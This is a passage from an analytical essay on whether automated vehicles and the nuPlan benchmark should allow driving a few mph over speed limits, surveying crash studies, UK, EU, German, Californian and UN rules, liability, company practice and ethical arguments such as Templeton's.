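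Neither study isolates the effect of obeying the limit. Waymo's car was stationary in 28 of its 64 reportable crashes of all types, and only 8 happened while it was travelling at 25 mph or more. Obeying the speed limit has nothing to do with why a car is hit while stopped at a light. Goodall's test cars may also have braked in ways that surprised the drivers behind them. Waymo's cars were also barely slower than other traffic. Campolettano and colleagues found that the cars' average speed was at most 2.3 mph below that of human drivers, and slightly above it on Phoenix's 45 mph roads.

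The results are still relevant to a planner that holds 30 mph where people drive 33, because that difference is also small. They don't extend to freeways, which Teoh and colleagues excluded because Waymo had no driverless service on them at the time. Streetsblog SF quotes a newspaper report that many drivers dislike being stuck behind a Waymo, but their annoyance isn't evidence that slow cars cause crashes.

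### Two to five miles per hour over

The next table applies three of these methods to excesses within nuPlan's scoring range. The first column of results uses Elvik's exponential model and the second uses the reanalysis of the Adelaide data, for the same excess over a 60 km/h limit. The last column extends Waymo's braking example.

| Speed on a 30 mph street | Fatal crashes if all traffic does this instead of 30 | One car's risk of an injury crash | Impact speed where a car at 30 would just stop |
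|---|---|---|---|
| 32 mph | +29% | +45% | 13 mph |
| 33 mph | +47% | +78% | 16 mph |
| 35 mph | +90% | +170% | 21 mph |

The Adelaide study and the braking calculation are the relevant evidence for an empty street. The braking calculation shows that a faster car needs more room to stop and hits harder if there isn't enough, but not how often such emergencies occur. The Adelaide study estimates how often, though its numbers for such small excesses come from a curve fitted to all the cars, including much faster ones. The underlying risk is also small. In San Francisco, about one person dies per 47 million miles driven on these kinds of street, so even a 47 per cent increase would mean roughly one more death in 100 million miles. In return, driving at 33 mph instead of 30 saves 11 seconds a mile.

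Studies of average speed apply to a developer with thousands of cars, or to a benchmark that influences many developers, because their choices can shift the speed of traffic as a whole. They can't show what a single driver should do when the surrounding traffic is also doing 33 mph, because that driver hardly changes the average. Solomon's curve applies to the single driver but, even taken at face value, is nearly flat within a few miles per hour of the average, so it gives little reason to think that being 3 mph slower than others is dangerous.

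The two kinds of crash also differ in severity. If a car travelling at 30 mph is hit from behind by one travelling at 33, they collide at a relative speed of 3 mph. A pedestrian is hit harder by a car at 33 mph than by one at 30, regardless of how fast other traffic is moving. The slower car can still indirectly cause a worse crash, for example if someone overtakes it into oncoming traffic on a two-lane road. None of these studies measures how often a 3 mph difference leads to that.

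## What the law requires of automated vehicles, and how deployed ones behave

A person who drives at 33 mph on a 30 mph street breaks the law, although the police would probably ignore it. Automated vehicles must obey the same limits, and the rules written for them contain few exceptions. The larger legal difference is that a company, instead of the person in the car, is increasingly held responsible for a violation.

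### International, German and Californian rules

In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, the hardware and software that together do all the driving. Manufacturers must show that their vehicles comply with traffic rules and match a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The forum adopted two texts because countries approve vehicles differently. UN Regulation No. 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) suits countries such as Britain, where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 suits the United States and Canada, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The second text binds manufacturers only once a country writes it into domestic law. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith expect Canada to do so in the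 coming years (*First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Traffic rules remain national, so the posted speed limit still applies to automated vehicles.

The UN regulation also forbids unreasonable disruption to traffic. Draft guidance that Britain submitted in April 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, makes it difficult for a manufacturer to cite this rule as a reason to keep pace with drivers doing 33 mph. The guidance accepts that other road users have to adapt their speed in normal situations, such as when a car joins a main road or slows for traffic lights. Its examples don't include driving at the limit in faster traffic, but a regulation that requires compliance with traffic rules could hardly treat a legal speed as unreasonable.

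The European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), also require the vehicle to obey the traffic rules of the country it is driving in.

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas, and included a procedure for a car that can't continue without breaking a rule. The car must put itself in a minimal-risk state, usually by stopping somewhere safe, and propose a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who can approve it remotely. A car stuck behind a broken-down lorry beside a solid white line can use this procedure, but a car surrounded by speeding traffic can't, because it can always continue legally by driving at the limit. If the car injures someone, its keeper is liable without proof of fault, as with any other car in Germany.

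California has a broader exception. Under the deployment rules it adopted in 2018, a manufacturer must certify that its vehicles comply with traffic law except when a violation is necessary to make occupants or other road users safer. A company could try to justify 33 mph this way, but it would need to show that driving at 30 is more dangerous, and the evidence for that is weak on city streets. California also makes it an offence to drive slowly enough to impede traffic, but it exempts drivers who are complying with the law, so a car can hold up traffic by obeying the limit without being penalised. A car slower than the surrounding traffic must still keep to the right.

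For years, California police couldn't ticket a driverless car for a moving offence, because the ticket had to name a driver. When officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo taxi for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they could only tell the company. Since July 2026, a state law has let officers issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which must report it to the Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice carries no fine, but the department can restrict or suspend a company's permit.

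### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* applies different standards to speeding at two stages. Before a vehicle may drive itself on public roads, the transport secretary must decide that it can do so safely and legally. To travel legally, it must have "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". The Act puts no number on that risk. The wording allows for occasional mistakes, which no developer could rule out, but it does not give cars a margin above the speed limit.

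Once on the road, an automated vehicle commits an infraction whenever it does something that would be an offence if a person were driving. The authorities don't have to prove intent, and the definition makes no allowance for small excesses, so 31 mph in a 30 mph zone counts. After a single infraction, the transport secretary may order the responsible company to prevent similar ones, fine it, make it compensate other road users for loss or even annoyance, or suspend or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation. Later regulations will set the maximum fine and may tie it to the company's turnover. The transport secretary doesn't have to use any of these powers, and could still choose to overlook 31 mph.

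The responsible company, called the authorised self-driving entity, will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer. The person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself. The Law Commission's *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced* recommended this immunity and gave exceeding the speed limit as an example of what it would cover.

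The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, designed much of this system. Their final report, *Automated Vehicles* (2022), describes a case in which a camera catches a car travelling at 37 mph in a 30 mph zone. The police write to the registered keeper, who sends back data showing that the car was driving itself, and the police refer the case to the regulator. A human driver might simply get a fine, but the regulator first asks the company how and why the violation happened, then chooses a sanction.

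British police rarely act below 35 mph in such a zone, so few cases of speeding below that would reach the regulator by this route. Police tolerance would therefore partly protect automated cars too, but less securely than it protects human drivers, because the company may have a record of every excess and the UK Parliament gave the transport secretary power to demand information when investigating an infraction.

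The transport secretary can't authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. The UK government published a draft in *Automated vehicles* in June 2026 and took comments until 9 September, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The first of the draft's ten principles is that self-driving vehicles should follow traffic laws, including speed limits and temporary restrictions such as those at roadworks. The draft's safety standard is that of "careful and competent" human drivers, which the government stresses is higher than that of an average driver. Many respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought that careful and competent driving included obeying the law.

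Under the last principle, if a company compares its vehicle with human drivers, or uses data derived from them, those drivers should be sufficiently representative of British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and "follow traffic rules". A company therefore couldn't easily defend 33 mph by showing that many people drive at that speed. nuPlan's recordings would also be poor evidence for a British application, because they come from drivers abroad, some of whom were speeding. A company might address the speeding by removing the scenes in which the driver exceeded the limit.

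### Should software get the same leeway as people?

In 2018 the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission asked the public whether an automated car should ever be allowed to exceed the limit "within current accepted tolerances", which in Britain means the leeway in the police guidance. They received 123 answers. About 60 respondents thought automated vehicles should never speed, and a similar number thought speeding might be necessary in some situations. Nobody wanted them to go much faster than the limit on ordinary roads.

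Motorists were more permissive when the RAC, a British motoring organisation, asked 2,201 members of its opinion panel about speeding within the police tolerance. Of these, 68 per cent would allow speeding to maintain traffic flow, 75 per cent to avoid braking sharply on reaching a lower limit, and 85 per cent for safety, such as overtaking quickly to avoid a collision. The RAC mentioned a benefit of speeding in each question but none of the risks, which probably raised these figures, and a panel of motorists doesn't represent pedestrians.

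Opponents objected that a police tolerance is not permission to speed. The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety (PACTS), a charity, thought it would be a misunderstanding of the guidance's purpose to apply the tolerance to automated cars. Phil Goodwin, a transport professor, said that tolerances allow for old, inaccurate speedometers and brief lapses of attention, neither of which should affect software. The Transport Systems Catapult, a government-backed innovation centre, predicted that any tolerance would become the new limit as manufacturers competed to make their cars attractive. That seems likely, because a company can set its cars to the highest speed the rules allow, without the caution or habit that may keep a person under the limit.

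Even PACTS, one of the strictest participants in the consultation, would accept minor, short-term variations in speed, for example where the gradient changes. nuPlan's speed-limit term is stricter here and penalises them.

Amey, an infrastructure company that supported some leeway, described a car overtaking a lorry on a two-lane motorway when it detects another lorry broken down ahead in the outside lane. The car may need to exceed the limit to pass the first lorry before reaching the broken-down one. PACTS answered that developers should program cars to avoid such situations. SEStran, a Scottish transport authority, also supported some leeway, which it thought might prevent dangerously sharp braking where the limit drops. In both examples the car speeds for a few seconds and for a specific reason.

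Only the argument from traffic flow would justify driving at 33 mph along a whole street. The Canadian transport department thought 5 to 10 km/h over the limit was arguably reasonable in traffic with human drivers, because differences in speed can contribute to collisions. But the studies behind that claim have serious flaws and give little reason to worry about a difference of 3 mph. The insurer Zurich pointed to the A9 in Scotland, which became safer after the limit for lorries rose from 40 to 50 mph. But that change made the higher speed legal, and average-speed cameras were installed on the road at about the same time.

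The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission made no recommendation for or against a tolerance. They concluded that nobody could write precise rules for every situation and proposed a forum for developers and regulators to discuss how road rules apply to automated cars. They cited Singapore, one of the places where nuPlan's cars recorded data, whose 2019 technical guidance ranks road rules by importance and puts safety before traffic flow. In a later consultation, 71 of 75 respondents supported the forum, and the commissions recommended it in 2022. It could advise the government but not change any rule. Motional, nuPlan's developer, also took part in the consultation process and hoped that international work would eventually produce "a comprehensive behavioural model". Parliament then passed the 2024 Act without a tolerance, so the ordinary speed limit still applies to automated cars.

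### Deliberate speeding and American liability

In the United States, the most expensive consequence of programming a vehicle to speed could be a lawsuit after a crash. A person suing for negligence normally has to persuade a jury that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would. Under a doctrine called negligence per se, breaking a safety law can be enough to prove this if the law was meant to prevent that kind of accident and to protect people like the victim. Some states treat the violation only as evidence of negligence.

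The victim must also show that the violation caused the harm. This is easy if the car would have stopped in time at the legal speed. If the car would have hit the victim anyway, the dispute is over how much the extra speed worsened the injury.

In California, whether speeding counts as negligence depends partly on the type of limit. Exceeding the standard 25 mph limit in a residential district does not automatically establish negligence, and the victim has to prove that the speed was careless in the circumstances. Exceeding the 65 mph maximum on a freeway can create a presumption of negligence, which the driver can rebut by showing that they did what could be expected of a reasonable person "who desired to comply with the law". A driver who missed a sign or unintentionally sped up going downhill might succeed, but a company that set its cars to drive at 70 mph could hardly claim that it wanted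 to comply.

Evidence is also easier to find against a company. A driver may deny having sped, but a developer has the software settings, the trip records and perhaps emails in which engineers discussed the choice. Every car in the fleet may have the same setting, so one successful lawsuit could encourage others. A victim might also seek punitive damages, which California permits when a defendant consciously disregards other people's safety. In the British consultation, PACTS said it found it hard to see how a manufacturer could escape liability after deliberately programming a car to break the law.

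American courts can still excuse a company for its car's speeding if the company shows that obeying the limit would have been more dangerous. That excuse fits well when a car briefly accelerates to avoid a collision. Routine speeding is harder to defend, because the company would need evidence about the road and traffic at the time of the crash. Courts have not settled how these doctrines apply to driving software, and that uncertainty gives a cautious company a reason to choose the legal limit.

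### What companies do

Google's early test cars sped on purpose. In August 2014 Dmitri Dolgov, then the project's lead software engineer, told Reuters that they would exceed the limit by up to 10 mph when the surrounding traffic did, because driving more slowly could be dangerous. The cars had a human safety driver who could take over. A year later a police officer in California stopped one of Google's small prototypes for holding up traffic at 24 mph on a 35 mph road. The car was slow because Google had capped that model at 25 mph.

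Google's project became Waymo, whose stated policy is that its driverless taxis follow posted limits. The policy includes freeways, where most American drivers exceed the limit and Waymo began offering public rides in November 2025. The average speeds that Campolettano and colleagues reported for city streets are consistent with the policy, but they come from Waymo's own staff and, as averages, can't rule out occasional speeding.

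A car designed to obey the law can still break it. Waymo's cars received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024, and in December 2025 the company recalled its software because cars had driven past school buses that were stopped to let children on or off. Neither problem involved speeding. If a Waymo car does exceed a limit, the cause is more likely to be an out-of-date map or a misread sign than a decision to keep up with traffic.

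Tesla lets drivers choose among speed profiles, ranging from "Sloth" to "Mad Max", in its Full Self-Driving system, which required constant human supervision when these settings appeared. Tesla introduced the current Mad Max profile in October 2025 and described it as faster than the next profile down, with more frequent lane changes. After reports of cars driving well above the limit, the US federal safety agency NHTSA said that it was in contact with Tesla and that the person behind the wheel remained fully responsible for obeying traffic laws. In the British consultation, an insurers' association was willing to allow some speeding to overtake safely but opposed letting a car exceed the limit at a user's request.

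In 2022 Tesla recalled almost 54,000 cars because their software could roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph when it detected nobody nearby. Many human drivers do the same, but NHTSA considered it a safety risk. A 2023 recall of about 363,000 cars partly concerned speed. NHTSA objected that the software might respond inadequately to changes in the posted limit, or to drivers who had set a speed above it. Tesla still offered speeds above the limit after both recalls, so the agency has evidently tolerated speeding more than rolling stops, at least while a human driver is responsible.

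That division of responsibility doesn't work when nobody is in the driving seat. Tesla launched a taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and customers' videos from the first days appeared to show cars exceeding the limit. NHTSA asked the company for information. A customer has no more control over the car's speed than in a Waymo, so it would make little sense to hold them responsible for it.

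### What a benchmark can tell a regulator

A benchmark can more easily show that a planner is unfit for legal deployment than that it is fit. nuPlan gives the planner the speed limit for each lane. If a planner regularly exceeds that limit on an open road with no emergency, it will probably do the same in a real car, and its developer would struggle to argue that the risk of an infraction is acceptably low.

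A high score is much weaker evidence. Suppose a planner drives at 60 mph throughout one 30 mph scene and keeps to the limit in the other 1,089 scenes of the usual test set. A regulator would want to know about that scene, but the planner's average speed-limit sub-score would still be 99.9 out of 100, and its overall score would fall by only 0.02 points. Even a perfect sub-score is based on only about four and a half hours of simulated driving. If violations occur at random, a planner that had none in that time could still average as many as one every hour and a half, at 95 per cent confidence.

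The test also misses the violations that the law commissions suspected would be most common, where a car fails to detect a sign or its developer fails to update a map after a limit changes. nuPlan can't catch either failure because it gives the planner the same limit that it scores against. Its scoring also seems to leave out temporary limits at roadworks, which the British draft principles mention.

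The speed-limit term also doesn't distinguish a violation the law might excuse from one it wouldn't. A planner that briefly exceeds the limit to avoid a collision could satisfy California's exception, but it loses the same points as one that speeds by the same amount, for the same duration, to save time.

Regulators need evidence about the whole vehicle and the company behind it. Under the UN regulation, a manufacturer must present a structured argument that its system is safe, show that its test methods are sound, and monitor its vehicles once they are on the road. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft of the parallel technical regulation also required manufacturers to define the conditions their system is designed for, including road types and speed limits. A 2025 Chinese proposal to the UN, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2025), has 398 criteria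 for testing compliance with traffic rules alone, and combines simulation with tests on closed sites and real roads. A planner's speed-limit score could contribute to the simulation part, provided the developer also reported how often, by how much and in what circumstances the planner exceeded the limit.

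## Whether common practice justifies exceeding the limit

A company has little legal freedom to program a car to do 33 mph on a 30 mph street. But laws can be unreasonable, and many people find it obvious that a car should drive as everyone else does. Whether they are right depends on how other drivers' speeding could change what a car ought to do.

### From what drivers do to what a car may do

The word "norm" can mean what most people do, what they approve of or what they are obliged to do. Most drivers on American freeways speed, and many motorists in the RAC's survey approved of a little speeding. But people can speed habitually without approving of it. For example, a parent who drives to work at 33 mph may still want everyone else to keep to 30 outside the school.

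The simplest argument from practice is that an automated car may do 33 mph on a street where most drivers do. This needs another premise, for example that drivers may do whatever most drivers do. That premise can't be right, because it would let drivers cancel any limit by ignoring it together. It would also permit speeding at the counters in Britain's 20 mph zones, where three quarters of cars exceed the limit. Appealing to what drivers approve of is little better, because the people most at risk from a car's speed are often on foot.

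An argument for exceeding the limit has to explain why common practice matters. Driving at a different speed from other traffic may be dangerous, a limit that everyone ignores may have lost its authority, or passengers may be entitled to the speed at which they would drive themselves. Any of these could be true on a freeway but not on a residential street.

The philosopher Patrick Lin argues in *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars* (2013) that ethics and law often diverge, and that speeding doesn't always seem unethical, for instance in an emergency or when there is no traffic. Neither example depends on common practice. Driving at 33 mph could be harmless on an empty street or endanger a child behind a parked van, whether or not other drivers do the same.

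### Reasons to follow the traffic

Common practice most clearly creates a reason to act when people need to coordinate. If everyone else drives on the left, that is reason enough for a driver to do the same. Speed is only partly similar, because driving on the left is as safe as driving on the right once everyone agrees, but pedestrians are worse off if everyone agrees to drive at 33 mph rather than 30. The need to coordinate is therefore a reason for a car to match the speed of surrounding traffic, but not a reason to prefer the higher speed in itself.

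A single car can't choose the speed of the traffic around it, so the danger of driving slower than that traffic still counts. The danger seems small when the difference is 3 mph on a city street. The argument for matching traffic is stronger on freeways. Brad Templeton, a technology writer who advised Google's self-driving car project, writes in *Going the Speed Limit* that a car that keeps to the limit on most American freeways has to stay in the right-hand lane, among merging and exiting cars and the slowest drivers. He adds that a company whose test cars never speed will learn little about driving in the other lanes.

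Another argument is that a limit nobody treats as binding isn't really the limit. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, many motorists disregard limits they consider unreasonable, and trying to enforce such limits can overwhelm the police and courts. On this view, the effective limit on a British 30 mph street is 35 mph, the speed at which the police suggest taking action.

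Baseball offers a parallel. Wang, Kamino and colleagues (2026), in *Inside Baseball*, studied the system Major League Baseball developed to judge whether a pitch passes through the strike zone, the area over home plate defined in the rulebook. They mention the speed limit as another rule that looks equally clear-cut. The league needed seven years to automate the judgement, partly because umpires had always enforced a mixture of the written rule and their own practice. The zone the system enforced in 2025 also differed from the rulebook's.

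The baseball parallel supports the idea that a rule can be applied differently from how it is written. But the league sets its own rules, and it chose the automated strike zone after years of trials and surveys of players, managers and fans. A company that decided on its own to treat a limit of 30 as 35 would be more like a team choosing its own strike zone, because companies don't set speed limits.

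At least some drivers also usually treat a limit as binding. On San Francisco's 30 mph roads, most vehicles are within the limit at any given moment. Drivers also respond quickly to enforcement. *Smartphone-Based Method for Automated Speed Enforcement* (2026) reports that by December 2021, speeding in New York had dropped by an average of 73 per cent at fixed camera sites in school zones. Drivers who slow down for a camera evidently knew the limit and could keep to it, so their earlier speed is poor evidence that they had judged the limit to be wrong.

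*Speed Limit* (2023) recommends that the authorities re-examine a limit that drivers widely ignore. If there have been few crashes, it might be rational to raise the limit, and if the limit is necessary, the police should enforce it more intensively. Either change would publicly close the gap between law and practice, without each company choosing its own limit.

The remaining reason to let automated cars exceed the limit is that passengers may want them to. Templeton compares an automated car to cruise control, which lets the driver set any speed and leaves the moral decision to the driver. He thinks people dislike technology that disobeys them or enforces the law on them. But a passenger can accept extra risk for themselves, but not for a cyclist. The comparison also fits taxis poorly, because the passenger neither sets the speed nor is responsible for it.

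### Templeton's calculation

Templeton also has a numerical argument that allowing automated cars to speed could save lives. He first summarised it in *The numbers say let Robocars exceed the speed limit* (2013). If a car won't exceed 65 mph on a freeway where everyone else does 75, some owners will switch the automation off and drive themselves. Human driving is more dangerous, so the extra deaths may outnumber those the lower speed prevents.

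He assumes that human drivers at 75 mph have one fatal accident every 180 million miles, and that automated cars have one every 360 million miles at 65 mph and one every 300 million at 75 mph. He also counts unproductive travel time as lost, and assumes that people can use 70 per cent of their time productively in an automated car but only 20 per cent while driving. A year contains about 5,800 waking hours. The table shows his results for 360 million miles of travel.

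| Who drives, and how fast | Deaths | Years of time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Automated cars at 65 mph | 1.0 | 282 |
| Automated cars at 75 mph | 1.2 | 246 |
| Humans at 75 mph | 2.0 | 740 |
| Automated at 65 mph for 80% of travel, humans at 75 mph for 20% | 1.2 | 375 |

If nobody takes over the driving, holding automated cars to 65 mph saves 0.2 lives but loses 36 years of time. If people take over for a fifth of the travel, as many people die as with speeding automated cars, and about 129 more years are lost. Templeton concludes that above this share, speeding is better by any measure.

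He mistakenly calculates the figure for human drivers with 10 per cent of driving time as productive, instead of the 20 per cent he states. With 20 per cent, human drivers lose about 658 years and the extra loss in the mixed case falls from 129 years to about 111, which doesn't change his conclusion.

The result depends much more on how speed affects risk. The share of travel at which the two policies cause equal deaths is:

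break-even share = (A75 − A65) ÷ (H75 − A65)

A75 and A65 are the deaths with automated cars at 75 and 65 mph, and H75 is the deaths with human drivers at 75 mph. Templeton's numbers give a break-even share of 0.2 ÷ 1.0, or 20 per cent. They imply that driving at 75 mph instead of 65 raises the risk of a fatal accident by only a fifth, although elsewhere in the article he suggests a quarter for accidents in general. Nilsson's power model, fitted to human traffic, gives a rise of 77 per cent, and Elvik's exponential model more than triples the risk. If we keep Templeton's figures for 75 mph and use these models to calculate the risk at 65, the break-even share rises to about 40 per cent with Nilsson's model or 52 per cent with Elvik's.

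The same change also affects Templeton's comparison of time saved with lives lost. He suggests counting each death as about 40 years of life lost, so the 0.2 deaths in his example amount to 8 years, far less than the 36 years of time saved. The loss rises to 21 years under the power model and 35 under the exponential model, the latter almost cancelling the time saved. None of these figures includes injuries. If an automated car reacts faster than a person, its risk might rise less with speed than the models predict, but that would need evidence.

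Templeton's argument gets stronger as automated cars get safer, because putting people off using them then does more harm. He assumes that automated cars have three fifths of the human death rate at 75 mph. If they had only a fifth, the break-even share would be between 4 and 15 per cent, depending on the speed model.

The weakest premise is that many people would take over the driving. Templeton offers no data for the 20 per cent, and his assumptions about time count against it. On a 30-mile trip, taking the wheel to do 75 mph instead of 65 saves less than four minutes, but the driver loses about 19 minutes of usable time, compared with 8 in the slower automated car. Someone who wanted to save time would leave the automation on. Some people would still take over because they were late or hated being overtaken, and others might refuse to buy such a car.

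A customer cannot take the wheel in a driverless taxi, but could drive their own car instead. The argument is also weaker on a 30 mph street, where driving at 33 saves too little time to give people a reason to switch.

Templeton would allow a car to speed only where most other traffic is speeding and the car is rated safe for the conditions. He would prefer the system on French motorways, where he says almost nobody exceeds the limit of 130 km/h (81 mph) because the police enforce it strictly. He is arguing for the best way to drive on American freeways as they are, and his argument would no longer apply if drivers there began to obey the limit.

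### Reasons to hold the limit

A car that speeds puts people at risk who gain nothing from its speed and never agreed to the risk. At 33 mph in a 30 mph zone, the passenger arrives slightly earlier, while a pedestrian who steps out faces a longer stopping distance and a harder impact. The lack of consent can't be the whole objection, because a car at 30 mph also endangers people who never agreed to it, and all driving would then be wrong. Somebody has to decide how much risk drivers may impose, and the objection to 33 mph is that the driver, or the car's manufacturer, has decided it alone.

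The case against speeding depends on the limit's authority, which comes from a public decision. Residents, drivers and cyclists disagree about the right speed for a street. The decision settles the matter, and all of them can contest it through elections and consultations. A driver who thinks the limit is too low has no more say than a neighbour who thinks it is too high, and the limit would protect nobody if each acted on their own opinion.

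Defenders of common practice can reply that officials set limits less carefully than this account suggests. Many limits are defaults or follow the speeds people already drive, and the police, who also answer to the public, ignore small excesses. These are good reasons to doubt that 30 is exactly the right limit, but weaker reasons for a company to replace it with its own, since the public can change the limit itself.

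Relying on police leniency is also unfair in practice, because officers don't extend it equally. *Some bias is evident when ticketing speeders in Burlington, Vermont* (Brenneis, 2019) describes an analysis of 4,089 speeding stops between 2012 and 2017, which found that young drivers, men and drivers from minority groups were more likely to get a ticket instead of a warning. Officers in Florida can record a lower speed than they measured, and nearly a third of speeding tickets there are for exactly 9 mph over the limit. A tolerance written into software would treat every passenger alike, but it would guarantee people in automated cars a leniency that other drivers receive only at an officer's discretion.

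Fairness can also be an argument for speeding, because passengers whose car keeps to a 30 mph limit lose time that other people save by breaking the law. Their complaint is legitimate, but the drivers who speed are at fault, and copying them would reduce the passengers' delay by putting pedestrians at greater risk.

A company's decision also differs from a driver's because it applies to many cars at once. If a fifth of the cars on a street ran the same software and drove at 33 mph instead of 30, the average speed would rise by 0.6 mph, and Elvik's model gives about 8 per cent more fatal crashes. The fleet would also become part of the common practice used to justify its speed. Other drivers might speed up to match it, and the company could then cite their speed as a reason to go even faster.

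A company also chooses its cars' speed policy in advance. Lin argues that people can forgive a human driver's bad split-second decision, but programmers have time to get it right and so bear more responsibility for the outcome. He is writing about crashes, but his argument applies at least as well to a speed setting that engineers can review for months. Central control also has an advantage, because a manufacturer can correct a mistake in every car at once, as Templeton notes. This makes a bad speed policy easier to reverse if someone recognises that it is bad.

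### Making human driving more like automated driving

The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids question the assumption that automated cars should be the ones to adapt to human drivers. They agree that mixing the two in traffic is hazardous. Automated cars follow rules strictly, while people drive just well enough to get where they are going and bend rules on the way. Each is also hard for the other to predict, because a person can't exchange a glance or a wave with software. Many commentators therefore want automated cars to drive more like people, and a consultant to a Dutch government programme proposed "naughty software" that would break rules where many humans do.

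Nyholm and Smids argue that whether automated cars should copy a human habit depends on whether the habit deserves copying. They think speeding does not, because it raises risk above the level society has agreed to accept. They suggest considering instead whether to fit ordinary cars with devices that stop their drivers from exceeding the limit, so that automated and human-driven cars would travel at compatible speeds. They also mention devices that prevent drunk driving, and they would consider leaving some situations to a human driver where the demands on that person are reasonable.

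Nyholm and Smids reject the objection that speed limiters restrict freedom. They argue that drivers have no legal or moral freedom to speed, so a limiter removes only the physical ability to do so. In 2015, Ontario's Court of Appeal upheld a compulsory limiter requirement that a lorry driver had challenged, although Templeton cites the case as a victory for the driver.

Another objection is that respecting people's dignity includes letting them apply the law to themselves, instead of making disobedience impossible. Some legal theorists hold this view, and Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor who studies automated enforcement, similarly said perfect prevention is even more troubling than perfect enforcement. Nyholm and Smids reply that safety on the road matters more than letting drivers apply the law to themselves, that drivers would still have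 many other rules to apply, and that dignity also includes protection from harm.

They add that safer technology can create new duties. Once automated driving is clearly safer, a person who still wants to drive should accept extra precautions, such as a speed limiter. This argument depends on automated cars being safer in the conditions where that person drives, and the evidence for that is stronger for some city streets than for roads in general.

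Their case is strongest against dangerous speeding. They deny that anyone has a moral freedom to speed, but they have in mind driving that greatly increases risk, and it is doubtful that going 3 mph over the limit does so. Because a limiter stops both mild and extreme speeding, the large benefit of preventing extreme speeding could justify preventing mild speeding too, but that is a different argument from saying that both are seriously wrong. Letting drivers override the limiter in an emergency would address much of the remaining concern. The European Union has required speed assistance in all new cars since July 2024, but drivers can override it or switch it off, so it is much weaker than the proposal.

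The proposal shows that the argument from coordination is incomplete, even if governments never adopt limiters. A mismatch between two groups of drivers is a reason to change something, but it doesn't by itself determine which group should change.

### Is habitual speeding an exceptional situation?

Almost everyone accepts that a car may break a traffic rule to avoid a crash. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, try to say exactly when, using American law. Their principles are numbered from 0:

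- **Principle 0:** The car owes a duty of care to every road user and may not breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another.
- **Principle 1:** The car may set a traffic rule aside if this is necessary to avoid an imminent collision, no lawful manoeuvre would avoid it, obeying would cause greater harm, and nobody else is put in danger.
- **Principle 2A:** Otherwise, the car obeys every explicit rule.
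- **Principle 2B:** Where a rule calls for judgement, the car may choose the manoeuvre that keeps traffic moving, provided the risk is reasonable.

They turn these into software by surrounding the car with zones. The outermost zone is for passengers' comfort. The next marks the smallest distance that satisfies the duty of care. A predicted breach of the innermost zone means that a collision is imminent. The automated car may break a rule only when a collision is imminent, not merely because another vehicle has entered the duty-of-care zone. It must also predict that it will be obeying the law again, or will have reached a safe state, by the end of its planned path, typically about ten seconds ahead.

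Their example of justified speeding is a car that accelerates past the limit to escape an oncoming vehicle when braking wouldn't help. Driving at 33 mph along a whole street isn't justified in the same way, because no collision is imminent, the car can always slow to 30, and it has no plan to return to the limit. A tailgating driver doesn't change this unless they are about to hit the car and a burst of speed would prevent it.

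In their 2022 principles, D'Amato and colleagues say explicitly that routine speeding by human drivers doesn't justify exceeding an absolute limit. One of them, the engineer Christian Gerdes, had earlier argued in work with Sarah Thornton that automated cars should treat traffic rules as flexibly as people do, because otherwise they couldn't coexist with human drivers. The principles still allow that flexibility in emergencies and for rules with words such as "practicable", which let a car cross the centre line to pass a double-parked van.

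Under some American speed limits, a driver may defend a higher speed as reasonable for the conditions. Principle 2B might apply in those cases, although the paper doesn't discuss such limits. A company would still need to show that the risk was reasonable, and it could not do so just by showing that other drivers take the same risk.

The paper's ethical foundation is easier to dispute than its legal analysis. D'Amato and colleagues treat traffic law, including court decisions and defences such as necessity, as a social contract that defines drivers' ethical duties. Anyone who thinks a widely ignored limit has lost its authority will reject that premise, which also conflicts with Lin's view that ethics and law often diverge. But D'Amato and colleagues also give a practical reason for obeying the limit. If automated cars obey it, a city that lowers it from 30 to 25 mph can expect them to slow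 down, whereas human drivers may not. They concede that strict obedience can make travel slower. A developer who thinks a rule does nothing for safety should raise this with regulators, which allows more public input than leaving programmers to choose which laws to follow.

### One speed limit, 52 programs

Anyone who wants software to treat the speed limit as people do has to write that practice down. *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), an experiment by Lisa Shay, Hartzog and two colleagues, tested how consistently programmers would do this. The researchers recorded a car's speed during an hour-long commute and asked 52 programmers to write software that would count violations and issue mock tickets. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military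 academy, and had two weeks for the task.

They all worked alone from the same speeds and limits. The researchers asked some of them to enforce the letter of the law and others its intent, and gave another group a detailed specification that a lawyer and a computer scientist had checked. The number of tickets for the same journey ranged from none to one for every reading above the limit, according to *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) later reported that the strictest approach could produce more than 500 tickets in the hour, or about one every seven seconds. The police never had more than two cars on the route on a given day and often had none.

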